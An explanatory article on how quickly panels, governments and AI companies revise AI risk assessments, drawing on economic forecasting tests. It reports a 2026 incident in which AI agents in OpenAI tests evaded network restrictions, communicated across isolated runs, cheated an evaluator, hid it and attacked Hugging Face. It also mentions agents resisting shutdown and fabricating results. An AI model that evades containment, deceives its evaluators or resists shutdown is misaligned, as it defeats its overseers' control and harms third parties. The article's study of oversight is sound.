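# How quickly institutional assessments of AI risk update on new evidence

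## What are institutional assessments of AI risk, and what does updating one involve?

An institutional assessment of AI risk is a judgement published by an international panel, a government body or a company about how likely or severe a danger from AI is. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, published one on 1 July 2026. Its evidence of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from laboratory experiments. The same month, AI agents (programs that plan and act towards a goal with little human help) got out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel released a second document on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that the conditions researchers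 had warned about had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

Eighty-two days passed between the two documents. Whether that is quick depends on how much the incident proved and how much harm the delay did, and people disagree about both. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel warns more bluntly, on the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. An outdated assessment makes this dilemma worse, though an up-to-date one does not resolve it.

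### Who publishes assessments

A consensus body publishes one agreed text on behalf of many experts, agencies or governments. Two such bodies cover AI in general. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, England, and has appeared about once a year, in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts worked on the first edition, advised by a panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

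"Consensus" is used loosely here. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts. The writers decided which comments to use. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility, so no government formally has a veto.

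The UN's panel works under similar terms. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members, who serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The members affirm "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. The panel must publish an annual report, with "thematic briefs" in between on fast-moving topics. The UN described it as a scientific body "designed to move with the technology".

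Neither body can simply publish the view of whichever member updates first. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. A body that fails to balance the two loses its authority, he argues. Some of the time members take to reach agreement therefore helps maintain that authority.

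Government institutes work differently. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-known example, tests models itself, in some cases before the public can use them. It can reach a finding without other countries' agreement, and its timing depends more on new models than on an annual calendar. But it needs access, and the UN panel observed in July that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

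An AI company typically assesses the danger of a new model around the time of release. It does this under a safety framework, which is its own published set of rules for testing models and responding if they prove dangerous. These rules tend to rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that the company sets in advance and that call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Except in the few places where laws have begun to apply, a company can revise its framework at any time without anyone else's agreement. In principle, this makes companies the fastest of these institutions to update.

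### From a finding to a response

A new finding must pass through five steps before it changes anything: somebody notices it, others judge it credible, the institution agrees on what it means, the institution publishes, and somebody acts. The finding that AI agents will break out of their limits in a working company, rather than a staged experiment, illustrates how each step can add delay.

Bengio named the general risk before the actual case occurred. At a public session in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he described agents with login credentials and internet access as a key emerging risk. The UN panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dates the actual case to between May and July. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network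 restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. So the panel's July report came out while this was going on.

The panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. One company's odd log file looks like a glitch until someone compares it with another company's. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has been collecting such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it had documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users had not wanted.

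Credible accounts of the incident took until 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the reports and what OpenAI had still not disclosed. For the worst cases, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, in addition to receiving written disclosures. Without that access, an outsider is largely checking a company's account against the company's own records.

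An institute can also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to science. Linford (2026), in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, relays a press report that the US government had asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, and dropped the request only in October 2026. If an institute cannot run a model, it cannot confirm or refute others' claims about it, however quickly its staff work.

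Agreement can stall even when nobody disputes the facts. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept that the agents intruded on another party's systems. They object that the panel treated this mainly as a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) rather than of corporate oversight. The panel acknowledged both readings. It called neglected basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation", but was more concerned that training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Still, 40 people had to agree on that order of emphasis, and they did so within 26 days of the technical reports, which is fast for any committee.

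They saved time at publication by releasing the brief unedited. It was also an off-cycle update, a revision outside the regular schedule. If the panel had held the material for its next annual report, readers might have waited until around May 2027, when that report is due to inform a UN meeting in New York. Annual reports cannot avoid such waits because each has an evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers consider no new findings, and then a publication lag while people review, edit and translate. Planning for the second *International AI Safety Report* began in February 2025, and the text appeared a year later. By then Bengio was describing "significant leaps in model capabilities" since the first edition, in a statement carried by AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

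Consensus bodies have less control over action than over any other step. The UN panel's brief reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable risks, but it made no recommendations and left the choice to governments. The steps can also happen out of order. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported by 18 August that members of the US Congress were demanding urgent action. That was more than a week before the technical reports and a month before the panel's brief. Politicians can act on a news story, but it is less clear that they should, since the later steps exist partly to filter out stories that turn out to be wrong.

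### Judgement, rule and conduct

When an institution is said to have updated, it may have changed its judgement (its stated view of how likely or severe a danger is), a rule (such as a threshold in a safety framework), or its conduct (what it tests, releases or holds back). It can change any one of these without changing the others.

In its September brief, the UN panel changed only its judgement, since it has no models to hold back or rules to enforce. A company, by contrast, could rewrite its entire framework without changing how it trains and releases models.

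Institutions can also change what they do before they change their official documents. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first restricted its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July 2026. A government can make such a request without publishing a new estimate of the danger or making a new rule, so anyone tracking only official documents could miss it.

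Institutions sometimes change their conduct before they reach a firm judgement about a risk. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies that released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not concluded that the models were dangerous, but losing confidence that they were safe was enough reason to add safeguards. An observer who waited for a firm finding of danger would have wrongly called these companies slow.

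Rules can be hard to observe too. In August 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but, as Hiscott and colleagues reported, decided not to make it public. Outsiders know the framework exists, but they cannot see what view of the risk it reflects or tell when it changes.

### How far evidence should move an estimate

There is a standard answer to how much a judgement ought to change, at least for estimates in numbers. Bayes' rule takes two inputs. One is the prior, the probability that someone gave the danger before the new evidence. The other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. It is easiest to apply with odds:

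new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an institution puts the chance that a danger is real at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. It then receives evidence that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 9), or about 31%.

Counting cases gives the same result. If 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, it will flag 8 dangerous models and 18 safe ones. So 8 of the 26 alarms are real, or 31%. People unfamiliar with the rule often guess 40% (four times the initial 10%) or 80% (the share of dangerous models that the test catches). Both are too high because 18 of the 26 alarms come from the much larger group of safe models.

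A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would take the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. Evidence from different institutions isn't always independent. The UN panel, for example, based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. An institution that treated the company reports, METR's findings and the brief as three independent reasons for alarm would count much of the same evidence more than once.

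Tucker and colleagues and the panel can disagree even if both apply Bayes' rule correctly, because they may assign different likelihood ratios. Someone who thinks almost any capable agent would have broken out of such a badly guarded test, whatever its training had done to its goals, will put the likelihood ratio for misaligned goals near 1 and barely update. The ratio will be high, and the update large, for someone who thinks a well-aligned agent would have stopped at the barrier.

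Few readers can check the calculation behind an institution's update. The panel explicitly declined to estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, so outsiders can't tell whether its members went from 10% to 31%, went from 10% to 12%, or had no number in mind.

### Slow is different from mild

An institution's assessment of a risk can be wrong because the institution is slow to update on new evidence or because it has a directional bias. A slow institution reaches the right answer late, while a biased one tends to describe the risk as milder, or as more severe, than the evidence supports, however often it revises its assessment.

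Two hypothetical institutions show how the errors differ. In each report, the first closes half the gap between its old estimate and the evidence. The second responds immediately but always publishes half the true figure.

| Report | What the evidence supports | Slow institution | Mild institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 21% | 16% |
| 3 | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| 4 | 10% | 18% | 5% |

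While the evidence points to growing risk, the slow institution and the mild one both rate the risk too low, and nobody could tell them apart from one or two reports. The difference appears in the fourth report, after reassuring news, when the slow institution rates the risk too high and the mild one still rates it too low.

Publication lag is one reason institutional assessments are slow to reflect new evidence. In its July report, the UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that pace holds, a figure that was right at an evidence cut-off six months before publication will be too low by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8 when the report comes out. This can happen even if the writers aren't timid, and the same lag would make the report too alarming if AI abilities were shrinking.

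Companies are the most obvious possible source of directional bias. The panel noted that developers define their own risk thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside verification, and largely design the tests as well. A company that profits from releasing a model has a reason to choose thresholds the model will pass. This motive doesn't prove that company assessments understate risk, but even weekly revisions would not remove it.

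Bias can also run the other way, and critics suspect the UN panel of it. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose this incident over others, and they accuse it of elevating the abstract risk of losing control while sidelining ordinary corporate liability. Their complaint is about the direction of the update rather than its speed, which was among the fastest of any consensus body on AI. In July the panel had made a "commitment to revision" and separately promised an analysis without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. Thematic briefs help with revision, but they don't make the analysis more balanced if the same people choose the cases in the same way each time.

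## How can we tell whether an assessment is changing too slowly or too quickly?

Nobody publishes the correct figure for an AI risk, so an outsider can't compare an institution's estimate with the right answer. Economists had the same problem with forecasts of inflation and unemployment, and partly solved it by studying how forecasters revised their predictions. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the revisions have certain statistical properties, whatever the evidence was. An analyst can check for those properties without being an expert on inflation or AI.

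### Why rational revisions are unpredictable

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a test flagged 8 of 10 dangerous AI models and 18 of 90 safe ones. Before running the test on a new model, an institution puts the chance of danger at 10%. If the test raises an alarm, the institution will move to 31%. If it doesn't, the institution will move to 2.7%, since only 2 of the 74 unflagged models are dangerous. The chance of an alarm is 26%, so the average of the two possible new estimates is

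0.26 × 31% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 10%

Before a test, the average of the estimates an institution might hold afterwards, weighted by their probability, must equal its current estimate. If that average were 15%, the institution would already have grounds for believing 15% and no reason to wait for the test before saying so. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates a martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one, which means the expected revision is zero.

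The direction of the next revision can still be easy to guess. In this example, the estimate has a 74% chance of falling. A rational forecaster can think a small fall is likely, as long as a small chance of a large rise balances it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied this reasoning to people who become much more worried each time a better AI model comes out. Some of them had fully expected better models, so the new one should have made them only slightly more worried. Carlsmith thinks this happens because a distant danger doesn't feel real, and because people leave what they already expect to see out of today's estimate.

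One of his examples concerns GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% today, while knowing how they would react to such a model, their beliefs are inconsistent.

Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival once faced with such systems. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

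He also notes that the chance of an estimate later growing x-fold can never exceed 1/x. An institution that puts a risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of its estimate ever reaching 10%. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would push its average future estimate above 1%, and its current figure would be too low. So if a panel's members expect, on average, to state a higher risk next year, they should state it this year.

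Some predictable increase in worry is reasonable, though. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger therefore expects to see no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position, and may well get more worried before getting less so. But in the boat example, the missing sign justifies a rise only from 8% to 10%. If the passenger jumps to 50%, either the old estimate or the new one is wrong.

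Carlsmith thinks that if last year's estimate was far too low, it is better to say "oops" and move the whole way at once than to defend the old figure for the sake of consistency. This matters a lot for an institution, because a series of small corrections looks prudent and a single large one looks erratic, even though the small ones leave readers with the wrong figure for longer.

### Do successive revisions go the same way?

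If a forecaster uses all the available information, their past revisions shouldn't help predict the next one. Nordhaus (1987) turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency*. The analyst calculates the correlation between each of an institution's revisions and the one before it, which should be about zero. A positive correlation is a sign that the institution underreacts to new evidence, and a negative one is a sign that it overreacts.

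The slow institution in the earlier table has a gain of 0.5, meaning that each report closes half of the remaining gap between its estimate and the evidence. When the evidence rose from 10% to 31%, it published 21% and then 26%, and if the evidence had stayed at 31% it would have reached 28% next. Each revision is half the size of the last and in the same direction, so anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next report. An institution that overreacts might jump to 42%, fall back to 26% and then rise again.

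We can apply the test without knowing the true answer or judging what the evidence meant, but every estimate must be about the same event. For example, an institution could repeatedly estimate the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack by 2030. If it instead estimated the chance of one within five years, the period would move forward with each report, and the figure could change even if nobody had learned anything.

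Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found positive correlations in 50 of 51 cases. Arai (2014), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections*, applied it to forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's rate-setters. Their revisions for unemployment were strongly correlated, while those for inflation generally passed the test. A committee can evidently be slow to update on one subject but not another, so a single verdict on a whole AI risk report could hide such differences.

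### Do revisions predict the error that remains?

Where the outcome eventually becomes known, the analyst can go further and measure how much evidence the forecaster left out. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed fitting this line through a set of past forecasts:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + unpredictable remainder

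The left side is the error that remains after the revision, and b is the slope. Suppose good news arrives and the forecaster raises the forecast by too little. The outcome will then tend to exceed the new forecast, so an upward revision goes with a positive error, and b is positive. If the forecaster raises it by too much, b is negative. If revisions are the right size, they don't predict the remaining error, and b is zero.

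In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model of noisy information, the slope also gives the gain. Each forecaster in a group sees the truth blurred by some private noise, and moves a fraction K of the way from the old forecast to what they see. When the analyst averages over many forecasters, the private noise cancels out. The average forecast therefore moves K of the way to the truth and leaves 1 − K of the gap open. Dividing the part left open by the part closed gives

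b = (1 − K) / K, and so K = 1 / (1 + b)

With a gain of 0.5, the group closes half of the gap, and the slope is 1. With a gain of 0.25, the slope is 3. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.2 for average forecasts of US inflation, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.45.

A positive slope is easy to misread, because a group can have one even if every member is perfectly rational. A member whose evidence is noisy should move only part of the way towards it. Sometimes the evidence is misleading and the member moves too far, and sometimes it is accurate and the member doesn't move far enough. If the member moves by the right fraction, these errors balance, so the member's revisions don't predict their errors. Averaging over the group removes the noise, but each member has still moved only part of the way, so the average moves too little. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in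 *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, therefore warn against using an average forecast to judge whether individuals underreact. They found that the same forecasters could appear to underreact as a group and overreact individually.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Broer and Kohlhas (2024), in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, note that noise in public information pushes the measured slope downwards. Everyone shares this noise, so averaging can't remove it. Many people who write about AI risk read the same few evaluations and incident reports, so a slope near zero wouldn't show that they had taken in all the evidence.

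### Does movement match the fall in uncertainty?

People who change their minds a lot should end up knowing more. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) makes this idea precise for the probability, p, of an event that either happens or doesn't. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence comes in.

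Their simplest example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and it always falls to zero by the end.

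In general, if an estimate changes from p to p′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). A rational forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero.

If a forecast moves more than its uncertainty falls over many revisions, the forecaster is probably overreacting, or forgetting older evidence each time something new turns up. If it moves less, the forecaster is probably underreacting, or reading new evidence as support for an existing view. A reader of Carlsmith's essay gave an example of excess movement: someone who expects to go from 20% to 30% and back ten times can't be a good Bayesian, because a good Bayesian would have less than a half-percent chance of doing so.

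An institution that ignores a piece of evidence completely will pass the test, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, because its estimates look just like those of a rational institution that never received it. A panel that published 10% every year and read nothing would have zero movement and zero fall in uncertainty, so the two would match exactly. Adding the true outcomes to the end of such sequences doesn't reveal the neglect either, as long as about one in ten of the events the panel rates at 10% happens. Partial neglect, such as giving each finding half its proper weight, is easier to detect. The analyst learns nothing from revisions that begin at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

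Augenblick and Rabin's main test also needs a lot of data. Their rule of thumb is to use it only when total movement, summed across all the sequences, is at least 3. A jump from 10% to 31% contributes 0.044, so an analyst would need nearly 70 jumps of that size. One annual report on one risk can't supply that many, but an institution that publishes monthly probabilities on dozens of questions might.

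### The right gain depends on how fast the world changes

A gain below 1 is often correct. New evidence contains noise, such as a badly designed test or an unusual incident, and an institution that fully adopted every new finding would be publishing the noise. Sabatini (2026), in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?*, describes the choice as a trade-off between responding promptly and being sensitive to noise. (A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through imperfect measurements.)

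For a quantity that drifts at random, an exact formula gives the best compromise between updating too slowly and too quickly. Let q be the variance of the real change between one report and the next, divided by the variance of the noise in each new observation. q is small when the quantity barely changes and the measurements are noisy.

Now measure every variance in units of the noise, and call the institution's uncertainty just before a new observation P. The best gain is P / (P + 1), so an institution that is less sure of its old estimate should move further. After the observation, the remaining uncertainty is also P / (P + 1), the same number as K. The world then drifts again before the next report, which adds q, so the next P is K + q. Once this cycle has settled down, the gain must satisfy K² + qK − q = 0, and the positive solution is

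K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives an equivalent formula and measures how long old evidence stays relevant by the number of periods until an observation has a tenth of the weight of the newest one.

| q | What it means | Best gain | Periods until old evidence has a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Typical real change is a tenth of typical noise | 0.10 | 23 |
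| 1 | Real change and noise are equally large | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 4 | Typical real change is twice typical noise | 0.83 | 1.3 |

An institution that closes a tenth of the gap between its assessment and the new evidence in each report may be updating at the right speed or far too slowly, depending on the subject. The right speed depends on q, the variance of real change between reports divided by the variance of the error in the evidence. If the institution's members learned their habits in a field where q was 0.01 and then moved to one where q is 4, they would still give weight to findings from twenty reports ago, when they should have stopped after one or two reports.

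An assessment published less often also needs a higher gain. The variance of random drift grows in proportion to time, so a q of 0.01 per month becomes 0.12 per year. If the annual report relies on one observation as noisy as a monthly one, the best gain rises from 0.10 to 0.29. Annual reports should therefore respond more strongly to each new observation than monthly ones, though this may feel wrong to authors who expect a yearly report to be steadier.

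According to *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, a lecture from the economics teaching site QuantEcon, Milton Friedman used the rule of moving a fixed fraction of the way in 1956 to describe how people forecast their incomes, but justified it only informally. Four years later, John Muth showed that the rule is optimal when the quantity being forecast drifts randomly and the observations are noisy. Shephard is concerned that q itself changes, so a fraction that was right for one decade can be wrong for the next.

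### A fixed gain falls behind a steady trend

Random drift goes up as often as it goes down, but some quantities in AI have mostly gone up. Suppose the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every six months, or twice a year, which is within the range the UN panel cited. Suppose also that an institution measures such a quantity once a year, without noise, and moves halfway from its old estimate to the new measurement. Values in the table are in doublings since the start.

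| Year | True level | Updated estimate | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The shortfall settles at two doublings just after each update. The estimate is four doublings behind just before an update, the institution halves that gap, and AI progress adds two doublings over the next year. Two doublings are a factor of four, so on the day of publication the institution says that AI can complete 15-minute tasks when the true figure is an hour. By the day before the next report, its estimate is too low by a factor of 16.

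With a gain of K and a trend of g doublings per report, the shortfall after each update is g(1 − K)/K doublings. When g is 2, raising the gain to 0.83 cuts the shortfall to 0.4 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3. A gain of 0.1, which would be excellent in a slow and noisy field, would leave the institution 18 doublings behind and make its estimates useless.

This institution revises upwards by the same two doublings every year, which is the kind of predictable update that Carlsmith describes. Its slow updating would be hard to diagnose with the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression. If every revision is the same size, the analyst can't estimate a slope, and the shortfall appears as a constant error. An outside observer therefore can't distinguish slow updating on a steady trend from a bias towards mild conclusions.

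The institution could avoid falling behind a steady trend by forecasting it. Each year it would add two doublings to its previous estimate before looking at the data, then apply the gain only to the difference between the data and that forecast. But if progress stopped and the institution kept adding two doublings a year, its estimates would settle two doublings too high, an error as large as the original lag but in the other direction. The debate over the right gain therefore becomes one about whether the trend will continue, which depends on knowledge of AI rather than statistics.

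### What the tests can't settle

Too few reports exist to apply the test for successive revisions. The test needs at least two revisions to make a single comparison, and the *International AI Safety Report* has had only two full editions, which provide one revision. Even five revisions in the same direction would prove little, because if up and down are equally likely each time, one institution in 16 would show that pattern by chance.

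Most AI risk assessments are also expressed in words, like the UN panel's view of severe loss of control, so there is no probability p to put into a formula. An analyst could code each statement as more worried, less worried or unchanged, and then look for runs in one direction, but this would lose the sizes of the revisions, which the other two tests need. Numerical estimates are less useful if they are coarse. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding a rational forecaster's estimates to the nearest 10% made movement look about 9% too large, and a scale of "low", "medium" and "high" is much coarser than that.

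Definitions change between editions too. A company that redraws a capability threshold may move a model from one risk level to another without having learned anything new about it. If an institution changes how it makes its estimates, a slope calculated over the whole period mixes the old and new methods. Frydman and colleagues make a similar objection in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors* to the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression, which relies on forecasters using the same strategy throughout.

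Averaging all of a panel's revisions can hide opposite mistakes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A panel with the same tendency might revise too much after a striking anecdote and too little after a decisive experiment, yet its overall record could look fine. The analyst should therefore sort revisions by the strength of the evidence behind them before averaging.

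Hindsight makes slow institutions look worse than they were. After an incident, people can easily pick out the three warnings that mattered from the hundreds that didn't. Analysts can reduce this problem by using only what the institution could have known at its evidence cut-off. Bordalo and colleagues did something similar when they compared economic forecasts with the first official figures instead of later corrected ones. Analysts could check American Cold War estimates of Soviet missile numbers against a later count, but many of the gravest AI risks offer no such check. If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, a 10% estimate made in 2026 could have been too high, too low or right.

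Without outcomes, analysts can't run the regression for those risks, and the other two tests can't detect directional bias. Suppose the mild institution from the earlier table updates rationally in private and halves each estimate before publishing it. Halving every figure in a martingale produces another martingale, so the published revisions are as unpredictable as the private ones, and movement still matches the fall in uncertainty. The institution therefore passes both tests even though every estimate it publishes is too low by a factor of two. Analysts can partly address this by testing an institution on related questions that do resolve, such as whether a model will reach a stated level of ability by a stated date, but they then have to assume that its habits on those questions carry over to catastrophes.

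Even with exact numbers and a known outcome, one sequence of revisions can't prove that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin use the case of a politician who wins an election only by avoiding any gaffe in the weeks before it. If each of three weeks carries an even chance of a gaffe, a rational observer starts by giving the politician a 12.5% chance of winning. With each week that passes without a gaffe, the estimate rises, first to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Every revision goes the same way, which looks like underreaction, but a rational observer would make this same series of revisions one time in eight. With many weeks and a tiny chance of a gaffe in each, the estimate rises in steps so small that no analyst could conclude from that sequence alone that the observer was irrational. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a similar possibility for financial markets, whose predictable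 updates about interest rates may come from rational learning about something that changes slowly.

Large swings are stronger evidence against a forecaster. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, which takes about eight swings between 10% and 90%. Augenblick and Rabin use a more complicated proof to lower that cutoff to about 2. But an observer who searches through 20 institutions for the most erratic one should expect to find something odd by chance. If the quantity being estimated has no upper limit, such as the expected number of deaths, even wild swings don't count against the forecaster. A small chance of an enormous toll can account for most of the average, so a rational estimate could fall year after year, provided that each year also carried a slight chance of a huge increase. To judge such a record, an analyst has to know how uncertain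 the institution was each time, and few institutions publish that.

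## Why might a group's shared judgement change more slowly than its members' views?

An institution can update too slowly even if everyone in it updates at the right speed. Averaging members' views can cause this, even without politics or caution.

### How averaging slows a group down

Suppose 25 panel members are estimating how many years it will take before AI systems can run a major cyberattack without human help. They start with the same estimate, with a variance of 1. Each member then gets private evidence, such as the result of a test they ran, with a noise variance of 1.5. The right gain for each member is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4, so each moves 40% of the way from the old estimate to the one their own evidence suggests.

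If the members' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out when the evidence is averaged. The average of all 25 pieces of evidence has a noise variance of only 1.5 / 25, or 0.06, so someone who could see all of it should move 1 / (1 + 0.06), or 94%, of the way from the old estimate to that average. But the average of the members' views moves only 40% of the way. If the old estimate was 10 years and the evidence averages 5 years, the panel will publish 8 years, although its members' combined evidence supports 5.3 years.

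One member's evidence might be a fluke, but 25 independent flukes are unlikely to point the same way, so the group has little reason to be so cautious.

A group's judgement should move as far as its members' views if they have all seen the same evidence. Twenty-five people who have read the same report have only one piece of evidence between them, so a move of 40% is right for the group as well as for each member. On most panels, members share some of their evidence but not all of it.

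| Share of the noise variance common to all members | Move the pooled evidence justifies | Move in the average view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| A tenth | 83% | 40% |
| Half | 56% | 40% |
| All | 40% | 40% |

Members of a real panel also talk to each other. If they share their evidence, each can update on all of it and the group no longer lags. The lag remains if they share only conclusions ("I'd say eight years"), unless somebody infers the evidence behind them.

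### What studies of economic forecasters found

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on economists, whose individual and average forecasts are both on record. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's slope of 1.2 for average inflation forecasts is one sign that the average adjusts too slowly to news. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) applied the same regression to 22 series of forecasts, including growth, unemployment and interest rates. The average forecast underreacted in 17 of the 22, but individual forecasters overreacted in 14. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters typically react to news about 50% more strongly than they should.

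If each of the 25 members in the panel example moves 60% of the way instead of 40%, they all overreact, but their average still moves much less than 94% of the way. Running the regression on such a panel would give a slope of about −0.3 for individuals and 0.6 for the average. In *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing*, Bürgi and Ortiz (2022) found similar slopes for real forecasts of US economic growth, between −0.23 and −0.30 for individuals and between 0.35 and 0.69 for the average.

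People may overreact because they trust their own evidence too much. Broer and Kohlhas argue that forecasters overrate their own information and underrate other people's. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (2025), Adam, Kuang and Xie fitted several models to the forecasts and found strong overconfidence in every model.

Other researchers find that individuals underreact too. In *Information Rigidities*, Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) examined nearly 190,000 growth forecasts for 36 economies and measured how well one revision predicted the next. The coefficient was 0.40 for average forecasts and 0.20 for individual ones, so by this measure averaging roughly doubled the underreaction. Inattention can't explain much of this, because 80% to 90% of the forecasters revised at least once in any three months. Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal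 Reserve Bank of Boston, also found underreaction among individuals, in surveys of American consumers and of professional forecasters in the US and Europe. It is unsettled whether individuals react too much or too little, but Bordalo's and Dovern's teams both find that average forecasts adjust more slowly than individual ones.

### Objections to these findings

Carelessness could explain part of the apparent overreaction. If a forecaster enters too high a figure by mistake, the revision is too large and the outcome comes in below the forecast, so the slope turns negative even if the forecaster's beliefs are rational. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, estimate that unsystematic mistakes account for 10% to 30% of forecasters' mean squared error. Bordalo and colleagues tried to rule this out by using revisions for one quarter to predict errors for another,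 and still found overreaction.

*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) questions what the test detects. A forecaster with limited data should use regularisation, which keeps a statistical model from fitting noise, but a rational forecaster who does this will fail the standard tests. Machine-learning forecasts, which can't be biased by concern for reputation, showed almost no bias one year ahead but strong overreaction two years ahead.

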